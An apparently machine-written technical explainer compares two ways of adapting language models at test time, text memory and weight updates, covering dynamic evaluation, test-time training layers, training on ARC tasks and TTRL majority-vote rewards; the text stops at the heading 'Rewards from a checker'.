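# Adapting language models at test time: text memory compared with weight updates

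## Weights and context: two places a deployed model can learn

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. It produces an answer by choosing one token after another. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which its developers set during training. In ordinary use the weights don't change after training, and earlier questions don't affect later answers unless someone arranges for them to.

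Test-time adaptation is any change after deployment that lets earlier inputs affect how the system handles later ones. It has most to offer where tasks resemble one another. A coding assistant that works in one repository, or a data assistant that answers questions about one database, runs into the same file layout and the same odd column names again and again. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, describe such a model as a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer:

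π_θ(y | c, x)

Here x is the task, y is the answer, θ is the weights, and c is the context, meaning all the text the model receives when it produces an answer. Strictly, the task is part of the context, but it helps to write it separately. For a model of a given design, the formula has no other inputs, so experience with one task can change the answer to a later one only through c or θ. A file that the assistant saved last week has no effect until its text enters c.

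### What each route involves

Adapting a model through its context means adding text before the task. When this changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights, researchers call it in-context learning. The added text usually comes from a text memory, a store outside the model that holds notes or past attempts and feeds them into later prompts. The context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can take in at once, limits how much text can be added. Mirtaheri and colleagues used Qwen3.5-9B, a model of about nine billion weights, with a limit of 131,072 tokens, and set aside 75,776 of those for past experience. Because this approach needs no access to the model's weights or gradients, it works through a black-box API, a service that only takes and returns text.

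Adapting through the weights requires a measure of error. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The loss L on a text is the average over its tokens. Older papers usually report the perplexity, e^L, instead. A perplexity of 100 corresponds to an even choice among 100 words at every step.

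In an early example, Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues (2010), in *Recurrent neural network based language model*, built language models for speech recognition from recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and carry a summary forward. A mix of three such networks had a perplexity of 151 on newspaper text with frozen weights, and 128 when the networks kept training as they worked through the test text. This is a drop from 5.02 to 4.85 nats per word, which means that the correct word received about 18 percent more probability on average.

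The training itself consists of gradient steps. The gradient, ∇L, records for each weight how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and one step moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets how far each update moves the weights, and it needs to be chosen carefully. The experiments in *Mind the Gap* (2021), which updated a model on news and scientific text as it read, used rates that varied twentyfold between collections, from 0.00005 to 0.001.

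Many systems leave the original weights unchanged and train a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers, the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, one 4,096 by 32 and the other 32 by 4,096. Training changes only these two matrices, which together contain 262,144 numbers, one sixty-fourth as many as the original. The 32 is the adapter's rank, the same rank Mirtaheri and colleagues used. An operator can store the adapter as a separate file and swap or remove it without changing the original model.

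Two terms in this literature mislead newcomers. *Dynamic evaluation* is a way of adapting a model rather than testing it. The model predicts a passage, takes a gradient step on it and moves on to the next. The name persisted because researchers did this while measuring perplexity on a test set, and *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (2019) still contrasts it with "static (normal) evaluation". *Parameter-free* adaptation changes no weights, but it still leaves plenty to tune. For *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, a system in which the model keeps its own notes, Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) had to write instructions for the curator, the model call that edits the memory. For the version that also looks up past examples, they had to decide how many to fetch per question, and settled on three after finding little benefit in five or seven.

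### Score first, then update

A system that learns from its test items invites an obvious objection: what is its score worth? The answer lies in the order of events. Each item serves first as a test and only afterwards as learning material. Mirtaheri and colleagues trace the scheme to what the statistician A. P. Dawid called prequential evaluation in 1984. Their version puts N tasks in a random order and treats the j-th one like this:

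1. The system assembles a context c from whatever it has kept so far.
2. The model makes k separate attempts at the task, all with the same context and the same weights. The fraction that succeed is the score p_j.
3. Only now does the system store something from the attempts, update the weights on them, or both.
4. The next task arrives.

The final score S is the average of the p_j. The agent may take further rounds at the same task to gather experience, but those rounds do not count toward S, so a high S has to come from what the agent learned on earlier tasks.

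The same logic applies to plain text. In *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*, Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2017) point out that their method conditions only on text the model has already predicted, so its probabilities are as legitimate as a frozen model's.

A strong model may score well with no memory, so a high score does not show that anything was learned. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) therefore run each system twice on the same items, once with its accumulated state and once starting fresh every time, and call the difference the gain. Mirtaheri and colleagues likewise subtract the frozen model's score.

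The protocol doesn't specify what the system learns from, which differs between text and tasks. When a model predicts a document, the next passage supplies the correct answer, but a task has no such built-in answer. In the experiments of Mirtaheri and colleagues, the environment returns a reward between 0 and 1, a success flag and a line of feedback, such as how many software tests passed. The curator in Dynamic Cheatsheet isn't given correct answers and has to judge the model's solutions itself.

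Continued training also helps only when what a model learns from earlier text in the stream is useful for later text. Mikolov and colleagues found that it cut the share of wrongly recognised words on their development set from 11.0 to 10.7 percent, but raised it on their evaluation set from 15.5 to 16.3 percent. They explained that the sentences in the evaluation set did not follow one another, so what the networks learned from one was of little use for the next.

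### Five questions about one database

Asawa and colleagues built a database of Amazon product data for Office Products, Electronics and Musical Instruments, spread over ten tables with deliberately cryptic names. The agent gets no description of the layout. For each question, it may run up to 15 exploratory SQL queries. A wrong answer scores zero, and a correct answer scores the fraction of the 15 queries left unused, so answering correctly after three queries scores 0.8 and after one query scores 0.93.

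Suppose five questions arrive in turn. The questions are invented, but the quirks they run into are those of the real database.

| Question | What the attempt turns up | Line added to the notes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How many Electronics purchases are verified? | Electronics is group `g2`; the column `vrf` is 1 for a verified purchase | Electronics = `g2`. Verified: `vrf = 1` in `g2_reviews` |
| 2. What does an Electronics product cost on average? | The price column is `prc`; the grader rejects an answer 100 times too high | Electronics `prc` is in cents, so divide by 100 |
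| 3. And an Office Products item? | The same column name, but in dollars | Office Products `prc` is in dollars, so do not divide |
| 4. How many verified Electronics reviews date from one given year? | The review time is in `ts` | Review time: `ts` |
| 5. Which Electronics products are wireless? | Electronics has no attributes table | No attributes table for Electronics; look elsewhere |

Now a sixth question comes in: what is the average price of Electronics products that have a verified review?

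In the memory loop, the system writes the notes shown in the right-hand column to a text file outside the model. The sixth prompt contains those five lines followed by the question, and the model's weights remain as shipped. The agent can write a nearly correct query right away because the prompt includes the group code, the `vrf` column and the cents. Asawa and colleagues estimate that a question like the first takes two or three exploratory queries without notes and one with them.

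A cruder variant, raw replay, skips the notes and pastes in the earlier attempts in full, including every query, result and verdict. This takes up far more of the context window, but it preserves details that a note-taker might leave out.

The weight loop changes the model's weights instead of writing sentences. The study by Mirtaheri and colleagues uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each attempt against the average reward of its group. For example, the model might make 16 attempts at question 2, of which the four that divide by 100 earn a reward of 1 and the other twelve earn 0. (This right-or-wrong reward is simpler than the query budget above.) The average is 0.25, so the four score +0.75 each and the twelve score −0.25 each. The gradient step makes the tokens of the four more probable and those of the twelve less probable. If all 16 attempts had failed, every score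 would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

With Mirtaheri and colleagues' settings of 32 attempts (two rounds of 16) and eight gradient steps per task, the system reaches the sixth question after 160 attempts and 40 gradient steps. Everything it has kept from them is in the updated weights of the LoRA adapter. The prompt contains only the standing instructions and the question, neither of which includes the word "cents". If the training worked, the model is now more likely to write a query that divides by 100.

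Written out, with subscripts for the number of questions already processed, the sixth answer comes from

- π_θ₀(y | c₅, x₆) in the memory loop, and
- π_θ₅(y | c₀, x₆) in the weight loop.

Nothing prevents a system from using θ₅ and c₅ together.

A note can state where it applies, so the lines about cents and dollars don't conflict. A gradient step on question 2 includes no such statement, so it may also raise the probability of dividing by 100 for Office Products, where that is wrong. Training on question 3 then has to lower that probability again.

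### What lasts, and for how long

In both loops above, the system still had what it learned at question 1 when it reached question 6. Much published work described as test-time learning does not aim for this. Mirtaheri and colleagues observe that test-time training methods mainly adapt the weights to a single input or task, or to a fixed set known in advance, and then reset them. With these methods, the discovery about cents could help on a second try at question 2 but would be lost by question 3.

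Text memory can be just as short-lived. In *Reflexion* (2023), often cited as a founding work on agent memory, one model call acts, a second scores the result and a third writes a comment that goes into the context of the next trial. *Competence-Aware AI Agents with Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)* (2024), which builds on the method, describes the comments as carrying lessons across episodes "for a given task". The comments therefore help with retrying one problem, and a good result there does not establish that they would help with the next problem.

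Drawing more samples differs from both kinds of learning. A system can often do better by generating a hundred answers and picking the most common one. But the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from learning because search and sampling usually leave the system unchanged once the query is over, whereas learning makes a lasting change. For example, the frozen baseline of Mirtaheri and colleagues made 32 attempts at every task, as many as the GRPO agent, but was in the same state at the last task as at the first.

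### A short history

Both routes are older than today's chatbots. Around 1990, language models based on word counts already used caches, which raised the probability of words that had occurred recently. In 2010, Mikolov and colleagues extended weight updates at test time to recurrent networks. They noted that a frozen network gives a new person's name the same tiny probability however often it recurs, and concluded that the network "should continue training even during testing phase". They likened the effect to a cache. In 2017, Krause and colleagues compared gradient updates directly with a neural version of the cache.

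Dynamic evaluation later fell out of fashion. The note *Dynamic Evaluation* on Gwern Branwen's website attributes this partly to proprietary cloud services and a preference for models that are simple to deploy. Agents with written reflections, including *Reflexion*, followed in 2023. In 2025, Suzgun and colleagues explicitly presented Dynamic Cheatsheet as an alternative to fine-tuning the weights, with dynamic evaluation as their example of such fine-tuning.

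## Dynamic evaluation: a gradient step after each passage

A language model's weights are a compromise across the vast number of documents it was trained on, each with its own author, subject and vocabulary. Krause and colleagues described this as a gap between a global distribution, which covers all text, and a local one, which covers the current passage. Dynamic evaluation starts from the trained weights and shifts them towards the local distribution as the model reads. It is the simplest form of test-time training, a family of methods that update weights on data seen at test time.

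### The algorithm

Take a text cut into segments s₁, s₂ and so on, and write θ₀ for the weights as training left them. The procedure for the i-th segment is:

1. The model predicts sᵢ with the weights θᵢ₋₁, and its loss L(sᵢ) counts towards the final score.
2. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, traces that loss back through the network to obtain ∇L(sᵢ). It stops at the beginning of the segment, so the work grows only in proportion to the length of the text.
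3. One gradient step gives the new weights, θᵢ = θᵢ₋₁ − η∇L(sᵢ).
4. The model predicts sᵢ₊₁ with θᵢ.

Like a cache, the gradient step makes a name that has just appeared more probable from then on. According to *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models*, it also raises the probability of other words whose embeddings (the vectors that represent words inside the network) resemble those of words already seen.

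A plain gradient step applies one learning rate to every weight, and nothing stops the weights from wandering off over a long text. The update rule of Krause and colleagues deals with both problems:

θᵢ = θᵢ₋₁ − η∇L(sᵢ) / (√M + ε) + λ(θ₀ − θᵢ₋₁) ⊙ R

M holds the average squared gradient of each weight over the training data. Dividing by √M gives smaller steps to weights whose gradients are usually large, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. The last term pulls every weight back towards its original value at a rate λ. The entries of R average one and are larger for weights whose gradients are usually large, so those weights are pulled back more strongly. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication weight by weight.

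The pull also determines how long the model retains what it learns. On the Penn Treebank, a collection of Wall Street Journal articles, the researchers used segments of five words and λ = 0.02. A weight with R = 1 then loses 2 percent of its displacement at every step, so half of what it learned from a segment is gone after about 34 segments, or 170 words. The researchers considered the pull especially important when a model generates text, because the model then trains on its own output and could converge on it.

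### From recurrent networks to transformers

The early gains were large. On WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles in their original order, dynamic evaluation lowered an ordinary recurrent network's perplexity from 103.4 with frozen weights to 59.8, a fall of 0.55 nats per word. A neural cache lowered a similar network's perplexity from 99.3 to 68.9, or by 0.37 nats. Stronger models gained less. Dynamic evaluation lowered the perplexity of the best recurrent network that Krause and colleagues tried on the Penn Treebank from 57.7 to 51.1, or by 0.12 nats.

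Dynamic evaluation still improves transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, although their attention mechanism already does part of the same job. Attention lets each position draw directly on earlier positions, so it could pick up an author's style from the preceding pages without a gradient step. *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* tested the method on Transformer-XL, a model that attends to stored results from earlier segments. Perplexity on WikiText-103, a larger Wikipedia collection, fell from 18.1 to 17.0 with plain gradient steps and to 16.4 with scaled ones, about 0.10 nats in all. The best decay rate on this collection was zero.

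Rannen-Triki, Bornschein and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation*, asked how far updated weights can replace a longer context. They joined the 100 test books of PG-19, a collection of books from before 1919, into one sequence of 11.8 million tokens and ran transformers of up to a billion weights over it. In a typical run, the frozen model had a loss of 2.26 nats per token. Continuous updating reduced this to 2.23. Updating within each book but restoring the original weights at the start of the next reduced it to 2.20, a perplexity about 6 percent below the frozen model's. Without the reset, the model started each new book specialised in the previous ones, and for a while it often did worse than the frozen model.

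The researchers also varied how familiar the model was with old books. For a model that had seen only web text, a 512-token window with updates used computing power more efficiently than a 2,048-token window. After fine-tuning on 10,000 books, the longer window was more efficient. Even then, a short-window model that adapted could match a frozen long-window model while using less memory. Updating helped in every case, especially when the text was least like the training data.

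### Measurements on current open models

Those were research models trained for the purpose. Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, applied the method in October 2026 to open models that people deploy, without preparing them for it. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP, a small network that processes every position separately. Saka kept the method simple, updating only the MLP's last matrix, its output projection, in the last quarter of the blocks. The model read in chunks of 128 tokens with a window of 2,048 and took one plain gradient step after each chunk, with no decay or scaling. Saka restored the original weights at the start of each document.

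Over 32,000 tokens there are about 250 steps, which together changed the updated matrices by only about 0.2 percent. Most of these models store their weights as 16-bit numbers, and individual updates were so small that they would have been lost to rounding, so Saka kept a 32-bit copy. The table gives the results on PG-19 books, with each model at its best learning rate. "Softmax" is the standard kind of attention, and "hybrid" models replace it with linear attention in three of every four blocks.

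| Model | Attention | Books | Gain, nats per token | Fall in loss | Fall in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | softmax | 98 | 0.216 | 7% | 19% |
| Qwen3-4B | softmax | 20 | 0.227 | 8% | 20% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | softmax | 20 | 0.145 | 5% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | hybrid | 20 | 0.012 | 0.5% | 1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | hybrid | 10 | 0.019 | 0.8% | 2% |

The last two columns describe the same gain, which looks larger in perplexity because perplexity is exponential in the loss. Saka converts between the two incorrectly, reporting a 16 percent drop in perplexity for Qwen3-1.7B in the last tenth of a book. The loss fell from 3.10 to 2.86 nats, which is a 21 percent drop in perplexity, from 22.2 to 17.5.

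Dynamic evaluation lowered the loss on all 98 books and all 100 court opinions, by about 0.15 nats. In the first tenth of a book, after at most 25 gradient steps, the loss was already 2.98, compared with 3.11 without updates.

Saka also compares updating the weights with lengthening the context. On 20 books, the frozen Qwen3-1.7B scored 3.093 nats with a 2,048-token window and 3.091 with the full 32,000 tokens. The adapted model scored 2.922 with the short window, a gain of 0.171 nats over the frozen model with the same window. Saka reports this gain elsewhere for a learning rate of 0.001, so the best rate would presumably have widened the lead.

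Updating the weights worked clearly better, but the frozen model was a weak baseline. Thirty thousand extra tokens improved it by only 0.002 nats, so it made almost no use of them. Other transformers do better on long books. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports one, fine-tuned for this purpose, whose perplexity kept falling throughout a 32,000-token context. A fairer test would compare dynamic evaluation with a model like that.

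Saka interprets the updates as shifting the model's predictions towards the document's vocabulary and register. The updates did not help the model answer questions about earlier passages.

### Rate, layer and number of steps

Saka varied one part of the method at a time on Qwen3-1.7B and 20 books. A wide range of learning rates worked. Rates of 0.0003, 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gained 0.121, 0.171, 0.203, 0.219 and 0.209 nats, respectively. At the highest rate, predictions on the first tenth of the book were slightly worse than with no updates.

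The choice of layer mattered more. Updating the last quarter of the blocks gained 0.219 nats, and updating a group in the middle gained 0.182. Updating the first quarter gained −0.032, with a margin of error that includes zero. This fits the idea that the updates act on word choice, which happens near the output. However, Rannen-Triki and colleagues got their best results from the middle of the stack. They updated one or two blocks at a time, in differently trained models and with a different optimiser, so the best location probably depends on the set-up.

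Taking four steps per chunk instead of one lowered the gain from 0.219 to 0.183 nats. The four-step version also capped the size of each update, so the comparison changes two things at once, but it gives no sign that training more on each chunk would help. Taking larger steps on more surprising text didn't help either, gaining 0.144 nats compared with 0.171 for a constant learning rate. The paper explains that surprise is a poor guide to step size because the most surprising tokens in a court opinion are docket numbers.

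The same method works on masked-diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a passage instead of writing from left to right. Saka hid a random share of each chunk and took the gradient step on the model's error in restoring it. These gradients are much larger than those from left-to-right models. At the learning rate that suited the Qwen3 models, Nemotron-Diffusion-8B's loss rose from 9.3 to 41.6 on the first book. With a lower rate and capped updates it improved by 8 percent, and DiffusionGemma-26B improved by 20 percent on books and 17 percent on court opinions.

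These larger percentages are not directly comparable with the 5 to 8 percent gains of the ordinary models, because the losses are different quantities. The diffusion loss gives extra weight to chunks with few hidden tokens and does not convert to the perplexities in the table. When Saka removed the weighting for Nemotron, the gain was 7 percent, about the same as for the Qwen3 models.

### Why hybrid models gain so little

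The hybrid models differ from the others, and a short derivation suggests why. In softmax attention, the model computes and stores a key and a value for every token, so the store grows with the length of the text. To process a new token, the model compares that token's query with every stored key and averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best.

Linear attention keeps a single matrix S of fixed size. For each token, the model writes a key k and value v into S, and it reads from S with a query q by computing Sq. S is an example of fast weights, which change as the model reads while its other weights stay fixed.

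How should S change when a new pair arrives? Ideally, reading with k would return v, so a natural measure of error is

½‖Sk − v‖²

The gradient of this with respect to S is (Sk − v)kᵀ. One gradient step with learning rate β therefore gives

S − β(Sk − v)kᵀ = S(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ

The right-hand side is known as the delta rule. DeltaNet, a linear-attention design, uses it as its update, and Gated DeltaNet, which the hybrid Qwen models use, adds learned gates. Both designs already take a gradient step at every token, with a learned β, during an ordinary forward pass.

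For example, suppose k has length one, v is the number 6, and S currently returns 2 for this key. With β = ½, the step moves the answer to 4, and repeating the pair moves it to 5 and then 5.5. The first term erases part of the old answer before the second writes the new one. If the block instead computed every gradient at S = 0, it would erase nothing, and the answers would be 5, 8, 11 and keep climbing. Sun and colleagues proved that this rule is plain linear attention.

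Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) proved in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* that the equivalence extends beyond a single matrix to small networks with several layers, and to updates with momentum, as long as the final layer is linear and has no constant term.

Dynamic evaluation, though, doesn't minimise an error between keys and values. It minimises the next-token loss at the far end of the network. Clark, Guu and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Learning Fast Weight Language Models*, supply the missing step. For any weight matrix W, the gradient from an earlier position i is eᵢzᵢᵀ, where zᵢ is the input that W received there and eᵢ records how the loss changes with W's output. If W has taken steps of size α on all earlier positions, then for a new input z it returns

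Wz − α Σᵢ eᵢ(zᵢ·z)

This is linear attention again, with the past inputs as keys, the new input as the query, and the error signals as values. The model finds earlier positions that resemble the present one and applies the corrections that would have helped there.

A gradient step on a hybrid model adds one more linear-attention memory to a model that is mostly made of them. A small gain is therefore unsurprising, but it isn't inevitable, because the new memory stores prediction errors while the existing ones store values computed from the tokens, and the two may hold different information. The case that hybrids gain little rests on Saka's measurements of two of them. At the learning rate that suited Qwen3-4B, the hybrid Qwen3.5-4B got worse on all 12 books tried. Saka treats this comparison as isolating the effect of attention design because the two models are the same size, but they come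 from different releases and may differ in other ways. Training two models on identical data, one with each kind of attention, would show whether the attention design causes the difference.

### Models trained to expect the updates

Everything so far has changed the weights of a model that never learned to make use of such changes. Ordinary training looks for weights W₀ that predict well as they stand. Dynamic evaluation then predicts token t with Wₜ₋₁, a set of weights that training never tried out. The alternative is to train on the loss that will actually count,

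(1/T) Σₜ ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

where ℓₜ is the loss on token t. Each training text gets the same treatment as a test text, updates included, and the outer training adjusts W₀ so that the updated weights predict well. Because each Wₜ₋₁ is itself the result of gradient steps, this requires gradients of gradients.

To measure the benefit of the extra training, Clark and colleagues added a small updatable layer to Transformer-XL, which had a perplexity of 17.3 on the WikiText-103 development set. Updating that layer only at test time lowered perplexity to 16.7. When the model had also trained with the updates, perplexity fell to 15.9, nearly matching the 15.8 from dynamic evaluation of the entire network with far less computation. The layer made the first occurrence of a word slightly harder to predict and later occurrences easier, which helped overall because about 70 percent of tokens in the collection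 are repeats. In early trials the benefit shrank as models grew, and the researchers doubted that it would help much at the scale of GPT-3.

Sun and colleagues built gradient steps into the network itself, using TTT layers in place of attention. Each layer's memory is a small model, either one matrix or a two-layer network, which the layer updates with a gradient step for each token it reads. The error has the key-and-value form described in the previous section, and the network learns how to compute the keys, values and queries during ordinary training. In models of up to 1.3 billion weights, perplexity kept falling as the context grew to 32,000 tokens, as it did for the transformer, while Mamba, a leading recurrent design, stopped improving after 16,000. The more powerful two-layer memory made better use of long texts but was slow on real hardware.

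Such layers may not work by memorising key-value pairs. Liu and colleagues retrained a language model of this type with the sign of every inner step reversed, so that each update increased the key-value error. If the layers worked by memorising pairs, this should have made the model much worse, but perplexity improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19. They attribute this to the rest of the network learning to compensate for the reversed sign, because training optimises the final prediction and not the inner error.

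Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, returned to the next-token loss of dynamic evaluation and trained the whole model for test-time updates on that loss. They first tried a toy model without attention, which takes only the current token as input. The updates barely helped when the model had not been trained for them, but with that training it did almost as well as a model with full attention.

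The full system, TTT-E2E, uses attention over the last 8,000 tokens and updates MLP layers in the last quarter of its blocks after every 1,000 tokens. Each of those blocks also has a second MLP that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in training. At three billion weights, TTT-E2E had a lower loss than a transformer with full attention at every context length up to 128,000 tokens, and it processed a prompt of that length 2.7 times as fast.

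Part of this lead is already present in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update, so it does not come from learning from the text. The researchers suggest that it is easier for weights to suit only the present passage than to suit everything that may follow. The updates preserve the lead. A model with the same 8,000-token attention but no updates falls further behind full attention as the text gets longer.

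TTT-E2E is much worse than full attention at retrieving a specific detail from a long text. In one test, the model has to repeat a pass key hidden in irrelevant text. With 128,000 tokens, full attention succeeded 99 percent of the time and TTT-E2E 6 percent, no better than the same design without updates. These results contradict Saka's claim that TTT-E2E improves retrieval. The updates compress the text, and compression tends to drop details such as a random string that doesn't help predict the rest of the text.

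Both of these systems had to be trained from scratch. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) showed how to convert an existing model. It keeps the model's attention and turns the MLP output projections, the same matrices that Saka updated, into fast weights. After each chunk, the model updates each matrix by adding a term computed from the matrix's inputs and a target. The main idea is to use a learned mix of the tokens that follow as the target, whereas earlier layers of this kind had to reconstruct the current token. So if B came after A earlier in the text, seeing A again raises the probability of B.

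The conversion took about 35 billion tokens of further training, and the comparison model received the same training without the fast weights. On RULER, a benchmark of retrieval and similar tasks in long texts, the converted Qwen3-4B scored 78.7 against the comparison model's 74.3 at 64,000 tokens, and 77.0 against 74.8 at 128,000. At 4,000 tokens it scored half a point lower than the comparison model.

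These gains come on top of full attention, and the fast weights could not replace it. Feng and colleagues also trained models of four billion weights from scratch with 8,000-token texts, and their RULER scores make the point:

| Design | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Sliding window with fast weights | 28.3 | 26.8 |
| Full attention | 45.8 | 38.1 |
| Full attention with fast weights | 50.0 | 43.8 |

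Fast weights recovered about half of what the sliding window had lost at 4,000 tokens, and somewhat more at 8,000. Newer work keeps the mechanism but changes the training target or the text used for training. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) replaces the target with the model's own internal state at the next position. In *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026), the model first picks out the relevant spans of a long input, then trains on them.

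## Training on the tasks themselves at test time

Dynamic evaluation improves a model's predictions of a text, but most users want the model to perform a task, such as solving a puzzle or fixing a query. Saka's updated models were no better than before at answering questions about what they had read. Training for a task needs a signal related to that task: similar text, a few solved examples, the question alone, or the result from a program that checks answers.

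### Similar text

The easiest training data to find is text that resembles the test item. In *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*, Hardt and Sun (2023) built a searchable index of the Pile, a public collection with 210 million training sequences. For each test passage, their system finds the 50 sequences with the most similar embeddings. Starting with the most similar, it takes one gradient step on each sequence, or one per chunk if the sequence is long. It then predicts the passage and restores the original weights. Training in the reverse order did much worse, even though the last steps might be expected to have the most influence.

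The table gives results for GPT-2 Large (774 million weights) in bits per byte. This is the loss per byte of text, measured with base-2 logarithms, so lower is better.

| Test text | Frozen | Neighbours in the prompt | Dynamic evaluation | Training on neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole Pile | 1.07 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 0.85 |
| GitHub code | 1.95 | 1.88 | 1.29 | 0.51 |
| European Parliament | 1.96 | 1.96 | 2.13 | 1.15 |
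| BookCorpus2 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The poor results for context in the second column are weak evidence about current models. GPT-2's window holds only about a thousand tokens, so most of the 50 neighbours didn't fit, and the model hadn't been trained to use retrieved text.

Leakage is a more worrying possibility, because the system searches with the same passage it is then scored on. Hardt and Sun therefore ran a version that searched with the first half of each passage and scored only the second. The loss of a smaller GPT-2 fell to 83 percent of its original value, compared with 82 percent when the search used the whole passage, so leakage of this kind explains almost none of the gain. Zhou, Lindqvist and Li (2025), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated the main experiments with 20 neighbours and found the same pattern, including on a newer reasoning model, which needed about 130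 seconds per test item on mathematics problems.

### A few solved examples

Some tasks come with their own training data. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), each task shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids. A single rule turns every input grid into its output, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right.

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, turned these pairs into practice exercises by leaving out each pair in turn and predicting its output from the others. With pairs A, B and C, for example, one exercise is to predict C's output after seeing A and B. Rotating, flipping and recolouring the grids and shuffling the order of the pairs gives up to 250 exercises. The system trains a new LoRA adapter on them for that one task, then answers the real question with all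 the pairs in the prompt. It also answers rotated and flipped versions of the question, undoes the transformations and chooses among the answers by vote.

Test-time training raised the score of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, already fine-tuned on synthetic puzzles, from 18.3 to 47.1 percent on the 400 public validation tasks. Starting from another group's fine-tuned model raised the score to 53.0 percent, and adding a system that writes programs raised it to 61.9 percent, close to the human average of 60.2 percent. The combined system scored 47.5 percent on hidden tasks.

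In experiments with a smaller model on 80 of the tasks, the full method solved 29. It solved 22 with one adapter shared across all tasks, 18 when the model trained on each pair alone instead of in exercises with other pairs as examples, and 13 without the transformed grids. The researchers had tuned their settings on these same 80 tasks, which may have favored the full method.

A revised version of the paper lists OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at 82.8 percent on the same ARC benchmark, well above the combined system's score.

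The experiment on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 mostly verbal reasoning tasks, is a cleaner comparison with in-context learning because it used no voting and no extra fine-tuning beforehand. Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights scored 40.9 percent with no examples and 50.5 percent with ten examples in the prompt. Training on exercises made from those ten examples raised the score to 57.8 percent, so the model learned something from this training that it had not learned by reading the examples.

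The gain varied by task. Twelve tasks improved by at least two percentage points, while two tasks got worse by at least that much. One of those two was evaluating Boolean expressions, which fell from 85.7 to 80.4 percent. The researchers suspect that training helps more with patterns and unfamiliar formats than with step-by-step computation, but they leave the question open.

### Questions without answers

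A deployed model often has only the question to train on. In *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train on the question itself, which amounts to dynamic evaluation on a stream of questions. Their method, TLM, updates a LoRA adapter to lower the model's perplexity on each input, giving more weight to inputs with high perplexity.

Why should predicting a question better improve the answer? If x is the question and y the correct answer, a small step of size η on the question changes the answer's log-probability by approximately

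η ∇log P(x) · ∇log P(y | x)

The change is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Hu and colleagues measured this product on 400 batches of 50 question-and-answer pairs from specialist fields, and it was not negative in 98.75 percent of the batches. They report improvements of at least 20 percent over the original models in such fields.

The check has three weaknesses. An average over 50 pairs can be positive while many of the pairs are negative, and an answer's probability can rise because the model has picked up the field's vocabulary. The rise may also be too small to change what the model writes. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models of three sizes one gradient step on invented facts. The loss on the correct answers fell, but the models never produced those answers when asked.

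Reinforcement learning can optimize a model's answers directly if there is a reward. *TTRL* (2025) has the model answer each question many times, and gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. It uses no labels, but it trains the model on the whole test set and then scores it on the same questions. A good result therefore shows that the model can improve on questions it has already practised, which is less than the score-first protocol requires.

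*TTRL* reports that the trained model can do better than the majority vote it produced before training, and nearly as well as a model trained on the true answers. A plausible explanation is that the votes are mostly right on easier questions, and what the model learns from those carries over to harder ones.

When the most common answer is wrong, the same procedure reinforces it. Suppose seven of 16 attempts give the same wrong answer, five give the right one and four are scattered. The average reward is 7/16, or about 0.44. Subtracting it gives the popular wrong answer a score of +0.56 and the right answer −0.44, the same as the scattered ones. After the update, the wrong answer is likely to win the next vote by a wider margin. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop, in which a false but popular answer keeps gaining votes.

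Taking more samples only sometimes corrects a wrong majority vote. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes errors caused by a small sample from those that occur because the model's most probable answer is wrong. If the model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and its most common wrong answer 35 percent, a larger sample will usually correct the vote. If the percentages are swapped, a larger sample makes the wrong answer more likely to win. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this is a particular danger on complex problems, where a majority may reflect a systematic error.

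Gathering better evidence about an answer is more promising than collecting more votes. The tool-verification method uses outside tools to check candidate answers. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) keeps the vote but rewards an answer only when agreement is strong. It also uses negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. A wrong answer can still pass a strict threshold if nearly every attempt makes the same error.

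### Rewards from a checker

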